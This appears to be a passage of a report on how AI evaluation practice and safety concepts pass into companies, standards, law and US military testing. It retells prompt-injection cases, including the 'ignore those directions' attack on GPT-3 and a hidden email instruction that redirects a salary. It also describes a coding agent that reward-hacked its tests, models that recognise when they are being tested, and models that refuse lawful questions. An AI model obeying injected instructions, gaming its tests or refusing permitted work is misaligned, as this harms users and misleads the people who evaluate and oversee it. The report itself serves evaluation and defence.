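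*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) measured how much scaffolds affect agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web searches and other tools. At the easiest level, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, by more than ten percentage points. At the next level, the gaps were larger for most models, and Opus, which is stronger than Haiku, was the most sensitive of Anthropic's models. Better models therefore won't necessarily be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

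The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how stable model rankings are when the scaffold changes, with higher figures indicating more stable rankings. The figure was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.15 for a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58. These results suggest that a buyer can sometimes trust a ranking but can't tell when from the score alone.

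In an extreme case, the choice of model has no effect on a benchmark score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran seven models in a scaffold that automated every decision, and all seven submitted identical output. Anyone comparing the models by those scores would have concluded that they were equally good.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 well-known benchmarks and found that none scored verification support. They applied strict criteria and accept that researchers from another tradition would have looked for other things. Still, the omission matters to any deployer that relies on people to check outputs, as the Pentagon does on GenAI.mil.

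### What published research covers

A company might hope that somebody has already studied a system like its own. Strauss and colleagues collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They took the papers from OpenAlex, an open research database, and from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They then used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to help pick out the papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories.

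The paper counts 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439, or about an eighth. That total is the sum of the safety and reliability papers and 8,261 papers that its table labels "All Generative AI", a group that may already include them. If it does, the share is about a seventh.

Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of corporate and academic papers for keywords related to high-stakes uses, covering settings such as medicine and finance and problems such as misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the corporate papers and 6 per cent of the academic ones dealt with these subjects. Company research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release.

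The 4 per cent is only a rough indicator of the share of research on deployed systems, because a keyword search picks up a laboratory study of hallucination and misses a study of a live system whose abstract uses other words. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, and their data end in early 2025. They argue that outside researchers should have more access to deployment data, and a low figure supports that argument.

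Their explanation for the shortage is still plausible. Developers hold the records of how people use their models, and they have commercial reasons not to publicise problems. Even their own research can miss business use. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered people who used Anthropic's app but not businesses that used its API. They also found little or no published research on how well other firms set up their own safeguards. So the insurer is unlikely to find a paper about a chatbot like the one it is planning.

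### How a company builds its own evaluation

The insurer can test its own chatbot, starting with real questions. If customers sent 40,000 questions about their policies last year, it could draw 400 at random and remove the personal details. It could then add 100 questions on rare but expensive matters such as subsidence, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate. The staff who adjust the chatbot's instructions shouldn't see any of the 500 questions, because they could correct those answers one by one without improving the chatbot's answers to other questions.

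The insurer then has to define failure, preferably before anyone has seen an answer. Wrongly telling a customer that the policy covers a loss is a serious failure, while a stiff tone is a minor one. The insurer can easily leave out a requirement that seems too obvious to write down. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a story from the computer scientist Ion Stoica about a coding agent that made a simple database roughly six times faster. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent had the program calculate each expected answer instead of looking it up.

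This is a case of reward hacking, and Stoica and his colleagues attribute it to two gaps. Nobody had written down that the database must store whatever users give it, which they call a requirement gap. The test data were also more regular than real data, which they call a model gap ("model" here means the assumed operating conditions). The insurer could easily leave a requirement gap too. If it checks only for wrong answers about cover, a chatbot that answers every difficult question with "please call us" will pass, so the insurer also has to count needless refusals as failures.

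One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues tested his product much as a safety engineer would. He listed the things that must not happen, turned them into requirements, and tied every test to a set of requirements, so when a test failed, he knew which requirement the product had missed.

Two experienced claims handlers then mark the answers against the policies, with some answers marked by both. If they often disagree on those, the definition of failure is too vague. Because handlers' time is expensive, some companies have another language model do the marking. Three of the 19 interviewees did this, while another rejected the method as a "black box". An automated judge can be badly wrong. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes one that gave a model marks above zero although all its submissions were wrong. The insurer should compare the automated judge's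 marks with the handlers' before relying on the judge.

The insurer should also set its release threshold before it sees the results, because with a launch date approaching it would be tempted to accept whatever score the chatbot got. Suppose its own call-centre staff are wrong about cover once in every 100 answers, and it decides that the chatbot must do at least as well. The chatbot gets 12 of the 400 random questions seriously wrong, or 3 per cent. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent, so the chatbot misses the threshold even at the low end of that range. For the same reason, a perfect score wouldn't have proved that the failure rate was zero. At 3 per cent, the chatbot would mislead 1,200 customers a year. The insurer could limit it to questions about renewal dates and claim forms and pass questions about cover to staff,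 which would be uptake in decisions.

Testing continues after launch, because customers ask new questions and developers replace their models. The handlers might check fifty live answers a week and repeat the whole test whenever the model or its instructions change. Customers' ratings are a poor substitute for these checks. A customer who is wrongly told that his policy covers flooding will probably click thumbs-up. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also can't show which of several possible failures occurred, as an interviewee who worked on legal research told van der Maden and colleagues.

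Many companies fall well short of this. Most of the teams that had tried to make their evaluations systematic said they hadn't got as far as they wanted. van der Maden and colleagues also cite a study of Microsoft teams, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3 per cent had proper evaluation mechanisms. A typical insurer is unlikely to be doing better than one of the world's largest software companies.

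Even a company that tests carefully may not know what to do with the results. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. Their interviewees had evidence that a product failed but couldn't tell whether the instructions, the document search or the model caused the failure. The insurer's chatbot may have given its 12 wrong answers because the search found the wrong page of the policy, or because the model misread the right one. Repeating the 12 questions with the correct page supplied by hand would help separate these causes. Without a step like this, the company may never get beyond uptake in procedure.

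### Systems that passed and then failed

*The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) provides some evidence on how well companies' own tests work. The technology news site surveyed 157 organisations in June and published the results in July. In the previous year, half of them had released an agent or another feature built on a language model that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer. A quarter had seen this happen more than once.

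The 50 per cent seems to be a share of all the organisations surveyed, although VentureBeat describes it as a share of those that run evaluations. Another 36 per cent reported no such failure, 8 per cent ran no evaluations before release, and 6 per cent didn't track causes closely enough to know, which brings the total to 100. Among organisations that did run evaluations, the share would be about 54 per cent.

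The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. All came from organisations with at least 100 employees, and nearly two-thirds from ones with fewer than 2,500. VentureBeat calls the results directional. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it produces both the research and a conference, VB Transform, as it discloses in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*.

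The headline figure may also sound worse than it is. VentureBeat counted anything from an incorrect output to a broken workflow as a failure, and didn't adjust the figure for how many systems each organisation released. If a company releases twenty features a year, and each has a 3.5 per cent chance of passing its tests and later failing a customer, the company has about an even chance of at least one such failure that year, even though most features that pass its tests don't later fail a customer.

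Other answers point more directly to a weakness in the tests. When VentureBeat asked what most reduced trust in automated evaluations, the most common answer, from 29 per cent, was that they match real-world outcomes poorly. Only 5 per cent fully trusted automated evaluations. Monitoring after release was often no better. About half of the organisations monitored only whether an agent was working, using measures such as speed, cost and error messages, and 23 per cent automatically checked whether its answers were right. If the insurer's chatbot quickly gave a customer wrong information about their cover, the first kind of monitoring would record a fast, successful reply.

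*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a larger survey, in which the communications company Sinch questioned 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. It found that 74 per cent of their organisations had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launch. Among organisations with the most mature governance, the share was 81 per cent, perhaps because they are better at noticing failures or quicker to act on them. In 16 per cent of cases, organisations withdrew the agent because nobody could work out what had gone wrong, which sounds like the results-actionability gap.

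VentureBeat also asked whether organisations would let an agent put code or system changes into use after automated evaluations, with no human review. In June, two-thirds already allowed this for low-risk agents or were preparing to. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share among organisations with autonomous agents fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20 to 42 per cent. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose, from 31 to 59 per cent, so companies appear to have been testing more while relying less on the tests alone.

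The July and August respondents were different groups of volunteers, and more of the August group had the final say over AI purchases. The figure also fell among those final decision-makers, from 88 to 61 per cent, so their larger share in August doesn't fully explain the fall. In August, 61 per cent of respondents whose organisations ran evaluations before release reported a system that had passed its evaluations and then failed a customer. Such failures may have made companies more cautious, but Plumb notes that the data don't establish a cause.

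## How standards, audits and law carry safety concepts into companies

A company that tests its own chatbot has to decide what to test for. The insurer's claims handlers would look for wrong answers about cover, but they might not think of someone uploading a photograph of a burst pipe with instructions to the model hidden in the image. A company can learn about such dangers from lists, standards and laws.

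Usually, a researcher first finds a weakness and someone names it. A professional body or government agency then adds the name to a list or standard. It can then pass into a law, an audit plan or the questionnaire that a large customer sends its suppliers. Finally, the company has to introduce a *control*, a measure against the risk, and keep evidence that it works. Prompt injection went from a blog post to a US government publication in less than two years.

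### Prompt injection, 2022 to 2026

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside, who was experimenting with language models, published examples of how input text could override the instructions given to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI sold other companies access to. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and write "Haha pwned!!", and the model did so. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" and pointed out that companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed.

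He took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A poorly written website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor who types a command into the name field can delete a whole table. The known fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon used prompt injection to make it threaten to overthrow the president. A day later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably prevent prompt injection. In April 2023 he added to his first post on the subject that a fix modelled on the one for SQL injection looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, for current language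 models.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes "Top 10" lists of software weaknesses. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates the first version of OWASP's list for language model applications to May 2023, and later versions to October 2023 and November 2024. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

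MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that it launched with Microsoft in 2020. On 6 November 2023 MITRE (2023) announced additions on generative AI, with two cases of prompt injection. In one, a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session and copy out the conversation. In the other, an attacker could obtain the key through which MathGPT, a service that answered maths questions, was billed for using GPT-3. ATLAS lists prompt injection as technique AML.T0051, which is defined in MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*.

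The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, defines two types of prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (Swaney, *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*). In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the system. In an indirect one, the attacker plants them in material that the system is likely to retrieve. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a guide to generative AI published in July 2024, also includes both types. Companies need to know the difference because a filter on what users type won't catch instructions planted in a web page.

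NIST has been slower to turn the definition into controls. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" that would apply SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. The overlay for language model assistants would deal with prompt injection, according to the security consultant Abaya. But the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists no finished overlay, only a concept paper and an outline of one for predictive AI. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", but this changed only the wording.

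Companies adopted the concept of prompt injection easily because anyone could demonstrate it with one sentence of English, and because it fitted the catalogues and test methods that security engineers already had. Most large companies employ security engineers, so someone was responsible for the problem from the start. These reasons have little to do with how dangerous prompt injection is.

However, the word "injection" may lead a security engineer to expect a fix like the one for databases, and no such fix exists. "Safety case" and "red team" are also familiar terms that bring assumptions with them.

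### From a questionnaire to a control

Suppose a payroll company has an AI assistant that reads employees' emails and can change the bank accounts their salaries are paid into. A thief sends an employee an email containing a hidden instruction to redirect a colleague's salary. Meanwhile, a bank that is a client of the company has sent it a questionnaire asking how it protects its AI systems against prompt injection.

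The company's instruction to the model to ignore any commands in emails offers almost no protection. Goodside tried much the same thing in September 2022, warning GPT-3 that the text might contain directions designed to trick it, and Willison records that the model followed them anyway. Newer models resist better, but OWASP still advises assuming that an attack will eventually succeed and limiting what the model can do when it does.

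A better answer is that the assistant can no longer change bank details and instead drafts a request, which the employee confirms after logging in. The company could support this answer with a record of the assistant's permissions and the results of a regular test with, say, fifty malicious emails. Giving up a convenient feature because of a safety concept counts as uptake in decisions. Yet both versions of the company would tick "yes" on a yes-or-no questionnaire.

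The 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 has a single appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's and MITRE's, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security software company Invicti. A compliance officer whose company already follows one of these frameworks can look up where prompt injection fits in it, and may be able to use one set of test results to answer several customers.

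### Hallucination, reward hacking and scheming

People commonly say that chatbots "hallucinate" when they state false things with confidence, but NIST and OWASP list this problem under other names. NIST includes it among its twelve risks as "confabulation", and notes an objection that the popular word attributes human characteristics to a machine. OWASP lists hallucination as one of several causes under an entry called "Misinformation".

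Unclear responsibility is probably a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar vocabulary. A hallucination can happen without an attacker, so it isn't obviously the security department's job. If an AI payroll assistant misstates an employee's pension contribution, responsibility might fall to payroll, the pensions team, IT or the model's supplier.

OWASP has some evidence that security specialists underrate misinformation. It based earlier editions of its ranking on practitioners' judgment, but for 2026 it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The project's co-chair told ReversingLabs that automated classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for a quarter. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, the widest disagreement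 on the list. It ended up seventh, two places higher than before.

NIST's list of twelve risks does not include reward hacking or scheming. NIST included only risks for which there was evidence in July 2024 and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. That rule was defensible, but it guarantees a delay, because a company that uses the document is relying on the evidence available in 2024. NIST did say that updates might add further risks.

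The ten OWASP entries for 2026 don't include either concept by name. The nearest is "Excessive Agency", which rose from sixth place to third. It covers systems that can do damage after an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output because they have more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. The remedy is to remove what they don't need. If the payroll assistant can't change bank details, a salary is safer whether the model was tricked, made a mistake or was pursuing some aim of its own.

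A company can therefore get part of the benefit of research on scheming without having heard of it, but it doesn't get the warning that reward hacking and evaluation awareness are reasons to doubt a good test result. Restricting permissions doesn't make the result more reliable. A company that has learned about AI risks only from the OWASP list may treat fifty harmless responses to fifty booby-trapped emails as stronger evidence than they are.

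Incidents have led lawmakers to take up loss of control. The preamble to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked, sometimes collectively, to defeat security protocols. In the order, the state asks experts whether developers should have to report a wider range of loss-of-control events. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* links the order to several recent incidents, including one involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Any new reporting duty would fall on the largest developers, so deployers would benefit mainly if someone published the reports in a form they could use.

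### What NIST, ISO and the EU ask of companies

Besides lists of particular dangers, there are more general frameworks for how a company should organise itself to deal with them. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to both developers and deployers. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. At the payroll company, governing would include naming the person responsible for the assistant, and mapping would mean listing what it reads and what it can change. The company would measure the risk with its booby-trapped emails and manage it by taking away the permission. The 2024 guide also counts poorly vetted suppliers and untraceable components as a risk, so a deployer that follows it has to ask its developer about both.

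ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers similar topics, but an outside body can certify that a company meets it. It requires organisations that develop or use AI to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess AI's risks and its effects on people, carry out internal audits and hold regular senior management reviews. A company chooses controls to suit its risks and must justify leaving out any that the standard lists. The certificate applies to how the company manages AI, so two certified insurers could have chatbots with very different error rates.

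The heaviest legal duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants and scoring borrowers. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and when it could be dangerous. Those instructions would give a deployer an accuracy figure for a stated purpose, which a system card doesn't. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs can take on the developer's duties too.

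The Act names automation bias in its article on human oversight, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it. The Act doesn't name prompt injection, though its article on cybersecurity refers to inputs designed to make a model err, which would probably include it. This broad wording won't go out of date as quickly as a list, but a compliance officer who doesn't already know about prompt injection won't learn of it from the Act. The preamble mentions alignment in a passage on the most capable general-purpose models.

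Most deployers don't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. An amending law, the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The home insurer's chatbot would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

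The army depot's maintenance summaries would also fall outside the Act's requirements, but because the Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. An army may still benefit from documentation that a supplier wrote for civilian customers of the same product, but the Act gives it no right to that documentation.

### California's rules for auditors

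A standard is less reliable when a company judges its own compliance. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, though neither requires any company to have an audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said that the industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework", as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

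Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only those on it may carry out a "covered AI audit" in California. The law defines this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, and must keep their reports for at least ten years. Newsom's executive order of 18 September requires the responsible agency to set up the register by 1 December 2027.

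Each audit report must describe its limitations and the remedies for any deficiencies, and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Checking compliance is useful, but a company can comply fully with lax standards. Even an honest audit of this kind would therefore not resolve Khlaaf and West's complaint that developers set their own limits.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary second tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, though the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria. Companies can count existing audits under the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 (a common type of report on a company's internal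 controls) towards the new requirements after a check for gaps. These older standards are therefore likely to shape what the new auditors examine.

The incentive to pay for an audit is legal protection, which the legislature weakened as it revised the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an early version under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the phrase is unclear. The earlier version would have given companies more reason to get certified, but it would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable.

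OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. That concern is reasonable for a deployer operating in many states, although the credit for earlier audits reduces the duplication.

California does require some audits. Under SB 1119, signed a day later, companies that run companion chatbots must have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state can also set conditions on what it buys, and in March Newsom ordered officials to recommend new certifications for companies that sell it AI. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest". Suppliers would have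 to explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*. The list doesn't include prompt injection, so a supplier could explain all three safeguards well and still sell the state an assistant that obeys instructions in strangers' emails.

### Does the paperwork change decisions?

Safety engineers have long complained about "paper safety", and the complaint applies to AI certificates as well. An auditor can confirm that a risk assessment exists much more easily than they can confirm that it is correct, and a company under pressure to pass will produce what the auditor looks at.

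OWASP (2026) said in a September announcement that people had downloaded the new list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. This shows demand for the document but doesn't resolve the complaint, because some readers may have changed a system because of the list while others may have wanted only the new numbering.

The incident record looks more promising because it covers what went wrong. Based on incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. If so, this is good evidence that a concept spread through lists and standards has changed what companies do and spend.

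But the low count could have other explanations. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in software that many customers use, so one company's badly configured assistant may never appear in them. Victims may not notice an attack, or may keep quiet about it. And if a hidden instruction leads an agent to delete files, a classifier might reasonably file the incident under excessive agency. To support its explanation, OWASP would need to show that companies with better defences suffer fewer successful attacks, and a count of public incidents can't show that.

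Sinch found that organisations with the most mature governance had withdrawn customer-facing agents somewhat more often than average. This is more direct evidence of an effect on decisions, since a company that only kept its records in order would have little reason to withdraw an agent. Still, the difference is small, the data are self-reported, and mature governance is a looser category than certification. Companies with more governance may also have more agents to withdraw.

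The objection is therefore right about what a certificate proves, but the process behind the certificate may still be useful. At the payroll company, the bank's questionnaire may be the only reason anyone looked at the assistant's permissions. An auditor could find out whether that review changed anything by asking which permissions the company had removed since the last audit, or by sending the assistant an email containing malicious instructions.

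## How military test guidance takes up machine learning concepts

Companies learn about AI risks mainly from outside bodies such as OWASP and NIST, but US military test teams also get guidance from their own department. In 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon published several documents explaining machine learning to people who had spent their careers testing radars, trucks and aircraft. They work in *test and evaluation*, the military process of checking whether a whole system is fit for a stated mission in realistic conditions.

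### Four kinds of test

In a February 2024 briefing, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, CDAO officials said they wanted to help testers with no machine learning expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution". That May, the CDAO (2024) announced four test frameworks, covering the model, systems integration, human systems integration and operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises all four. A hypothetical drone whose camera picks out tanks for an analyst to check can show how the frameworks fit together.

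To test a model that finds tanks, a team divides its labelled photographs into three sets. It uses one to train the model, another to guide the training, and the third to measure how well the model finds tanks in new photographs. The team then decides whether the model is good enough for the mission or needs more training or better data. It also records the model's purpose and known faults in a *model card*, and the origin of the photographs in a *data card*. The CDAO's testers warn that a team will almost certainly divide its data wrongly the first time, so it should save some data for later.

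Systems integration testing begins once the model has been tested on its own and the drone works reliably without it. Engineers add the model to the drone in small steps and check functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability. A dirty lens or a new piece of hardware may make the model perform worse. The engineers then decide whether to accept the combination, adjust the drone or retrain the model. If they retrain it, they have to repeat the earlier tests.

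Human systems integration testing covers the analysts as well as the machine. The CDAO's framework includes 13 concepts, among them workload, trust and knowledge of the system's limits. To assess trust, testers compare how much analysts rely on the drone with how well it performs in the same conditions. They should test the training on ordinary personnel rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. The results help determine how to divide the work between analyst and machine, what the screen shows and what training people need. Such tests could have shown that the army depot's mechanics had stopped inspecting brakes. But the CDAO found no ready-made way to measure two of the 13 concepts: the effect of a system's explanations and the emergence of unexpected behaviour.

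In operational testing, a unit flies the drone on representative missions against people who are trying to hide their tanks. This gives the most realistic evidence to the official who decides whether to field the drone. The official may approve a limited rollout first. Testers and users should agree on how far performance can fall after fielding before somebody has to act.

The software the CDAO built for testers covered less than its frameworks did. In early 2024, its JATIC toolset dealt only with model testing, starting with models that classify images or detect objects. This focus was sensible because tools for testing models can serve many different missions, but it meant that programmes got the most help with the kind of test that most resembles a researcher's benchmark.

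### Guidance for generative AI

In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defence set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* lists hallucinations, security vulnerabilities and "limited test and evaluation techniques" among its problems. The task force wanted leaders to use generative AI only where it was well suited, and users to understand its limits before relying on it for anything critical to safety or security.

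It also recommended putting test teams inside pilot projects and writing plain-language guidance for users. The CDAO then proposed to close the task force and divide up its work. The CDAO acknowledged that the department did not yet have the test methods it needed. It would itself watch for new methods and adopt them, with help from the Pentagon's operational test office.

On 11 December 2024 the CDAO published a toolkit that turns an earlier memo on the risks of generative AI into questions and tools for project leaders (*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). It follows the structure of the Responsible AI toolkit of November 2023 and adds 33 tools. One part helps a project leader decide whether generative AI is the right technology. This is uptake in decisions if it leads a supply office to use an ordinary database search instead, but only uptake in procedure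 if the leader fills in the form after choosing a chatbot.

The February 2025 guidebook is much more detailed, but it leaves most of the subject to a later release. The Department of Defense describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". People use these models for tasks nobody trained them to do, so a tester may have to find out which tasks a model does reliably and how well it does each one. Ten months after the guidebook came out, the department opened GenAI.mil, which offers generative models. The department's most detailed test guidance therefore suited the imaginary drone better than it suited the department's largest deployment of AI.

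### Four concepts in the documents

Four concepts from machine learning research matter especially to testers: reward hacking, evaluation awareness, distribution shift and adversarial inputs. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, as when a tank detector trained on summer photographs has to work in snow. *Adversarial inputs* are designed by an opponent to make a model fail, such as a pattern on a tank's roof that makes the detector misclassify the tank as a bus.

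| Concept | CDAO briefing, February 2024 | Task Force Lima summary | Guidebook, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Lists a tool that measures drift between datasets | Not named | Advises checks on training data and monitoring after fielding |
| Adversarial inputs | Lists libraries of attacks | Refers only to security vulnerabilities | Advises adversarial searches and a threat model |
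| Reward hacking | A label on a slide | Not named | Advises early tests, with little detail |
| Evaluation awareness | Not named | Not named | Not among its recurring challenges |

The guidebook treats distribution shift mainly under the name "drift". The Department of Defense advises testers to check whether the training data cover the whole mission and to keep measuring performance after fielding. The guidebook also describes a design called runtime assurance, which pairs the model with a simpler, more dependable program. A third component checks each input. If the input lies outside the range of the training data, or a tiny change to it would alter the model's output, the simpler program takes over. Testers then have more to check, including whether the switch happens in time and whether the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, they also have to allow for tiredness and inattention.

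DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, encountered the problem with fighter aircraft. In August 2020 a program built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to nil in a simulator. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, and it won with head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid pilots to practise. In December 2022 DARPA's teams began flying such programs in the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. Ryan Hefron, who managed the work, said afterwards that the teams had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulated results, as he had expected.

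By September 2023 the teams had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The aircraft had also flown against a human-piloted F-16. The five-nil win was good evidence of how a program would fight in that simulator, but not of how it would handle a real aircraft. The differences between the simulator and real flight did little harm because DARPA expected them and flew with people who could take over.

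Military test guidance covers adversarial inputs most fully, perhaps because militaries have long tested equipment against an enemy. The Department of Defense calls adversarial testing the machine learning counterpart of testing a system under attack. According to its guidebook, ordinary test plans miss the problem because testers usually choose a spread of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. An aircraft tested at 10,000 and 20,000 feet, for example, should behave predictably at 15,000. But a machine learning model can fail badly between two conditions in which it did well. To find such failures, testers use each result to choose the next input and work towards the model's weak points. They should also record who might attack the system and how, including by tampering with its training data.

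The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force cannot test for every way an attacker might break into an AI model, and called for several layers of defence. Prompt injection is the obvious adversarial input for a chatbot, but it falls largely under the generative AI testing that the guidebook postpones.

The term "reward hacking" had reached the Pentagon by February 2024. The CDAO briefing includes "Gamification & Reward Hacking" on a slide of AI characteristics that can make existing test problems worse. The slides neither define the term nor describe a test for it, though a speaker may well have explained it aloud.

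A year later, the Department of Defense went further in the guidebook, making it a key job of developmental testers to detect and diagnose reward hacking in models that learn by trial and error. The guidebook explains the term with an example much like that of the call centre. Under its guidance, early tests should find out how prone a design is to reward hacking, but it gives little detail on how to run them.

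The guidebook's best advice on the subject is in a passage about contracts, which imagines a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. The department pays the contractor for detecting as many attacks as possible, so training penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector gives constant false alarms and becomes useless on a mission. The guidebook treats this as a badly chosen measure and does not call it reward hacking, although the mechanism is much the same. Testers can act on the advice straight away by asking what the developers are trying to maximise and what the contractor gets paid for.

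Neither the briefing nor the Task Force Lima summary mentions evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The guidebook's five recurring challenges include unpredictable outputs and opaque models, but not this. It hardly matters for the tank detector, which would process a test photograph like any other. But the wording of a question can give a language model clues that it is being tested. Realistic operational tests offer fewer of these clues, which reduces the problem. Still, a tester who has never heard of evaluation awareness is unlikely to give the model the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work, and compare the results.

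### A benchmark on the laws of war

Researchers outside the department have also tried to build military tests. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models know the legal and ethical rules that US forces must follow. The researchers took clauses from the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps teaching material on the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, and used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to turn them into multiple-choice questions. They removed near-duplicates and checked by hand that the source supported each answer, which left 519 questions in 12 categories, such as the treatment of detainees and accurate reporting.

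The abstract refers to 21 commercial models, but some were open-source and the results table lists only 20. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, with an average of 95.4 per cent, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, with 81.1 per cent. Models were better at recognising facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing one duty against another. Most of the models tested are small or have since been superseded, so newer ones might well score higher.

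Some models also refused to answer lawful questions. Johns and colleagues suspect that words such as "engage" triggered violence filters. Refusals were rare, and Qwen 3 Next 80B, which refused the most questions, refused nine (1.7 per cent). The paper is inconsistent about DeepSeek R1, since its text describes refusals in nine categories but its table records only seven refused questions, and each question belongs to one category.

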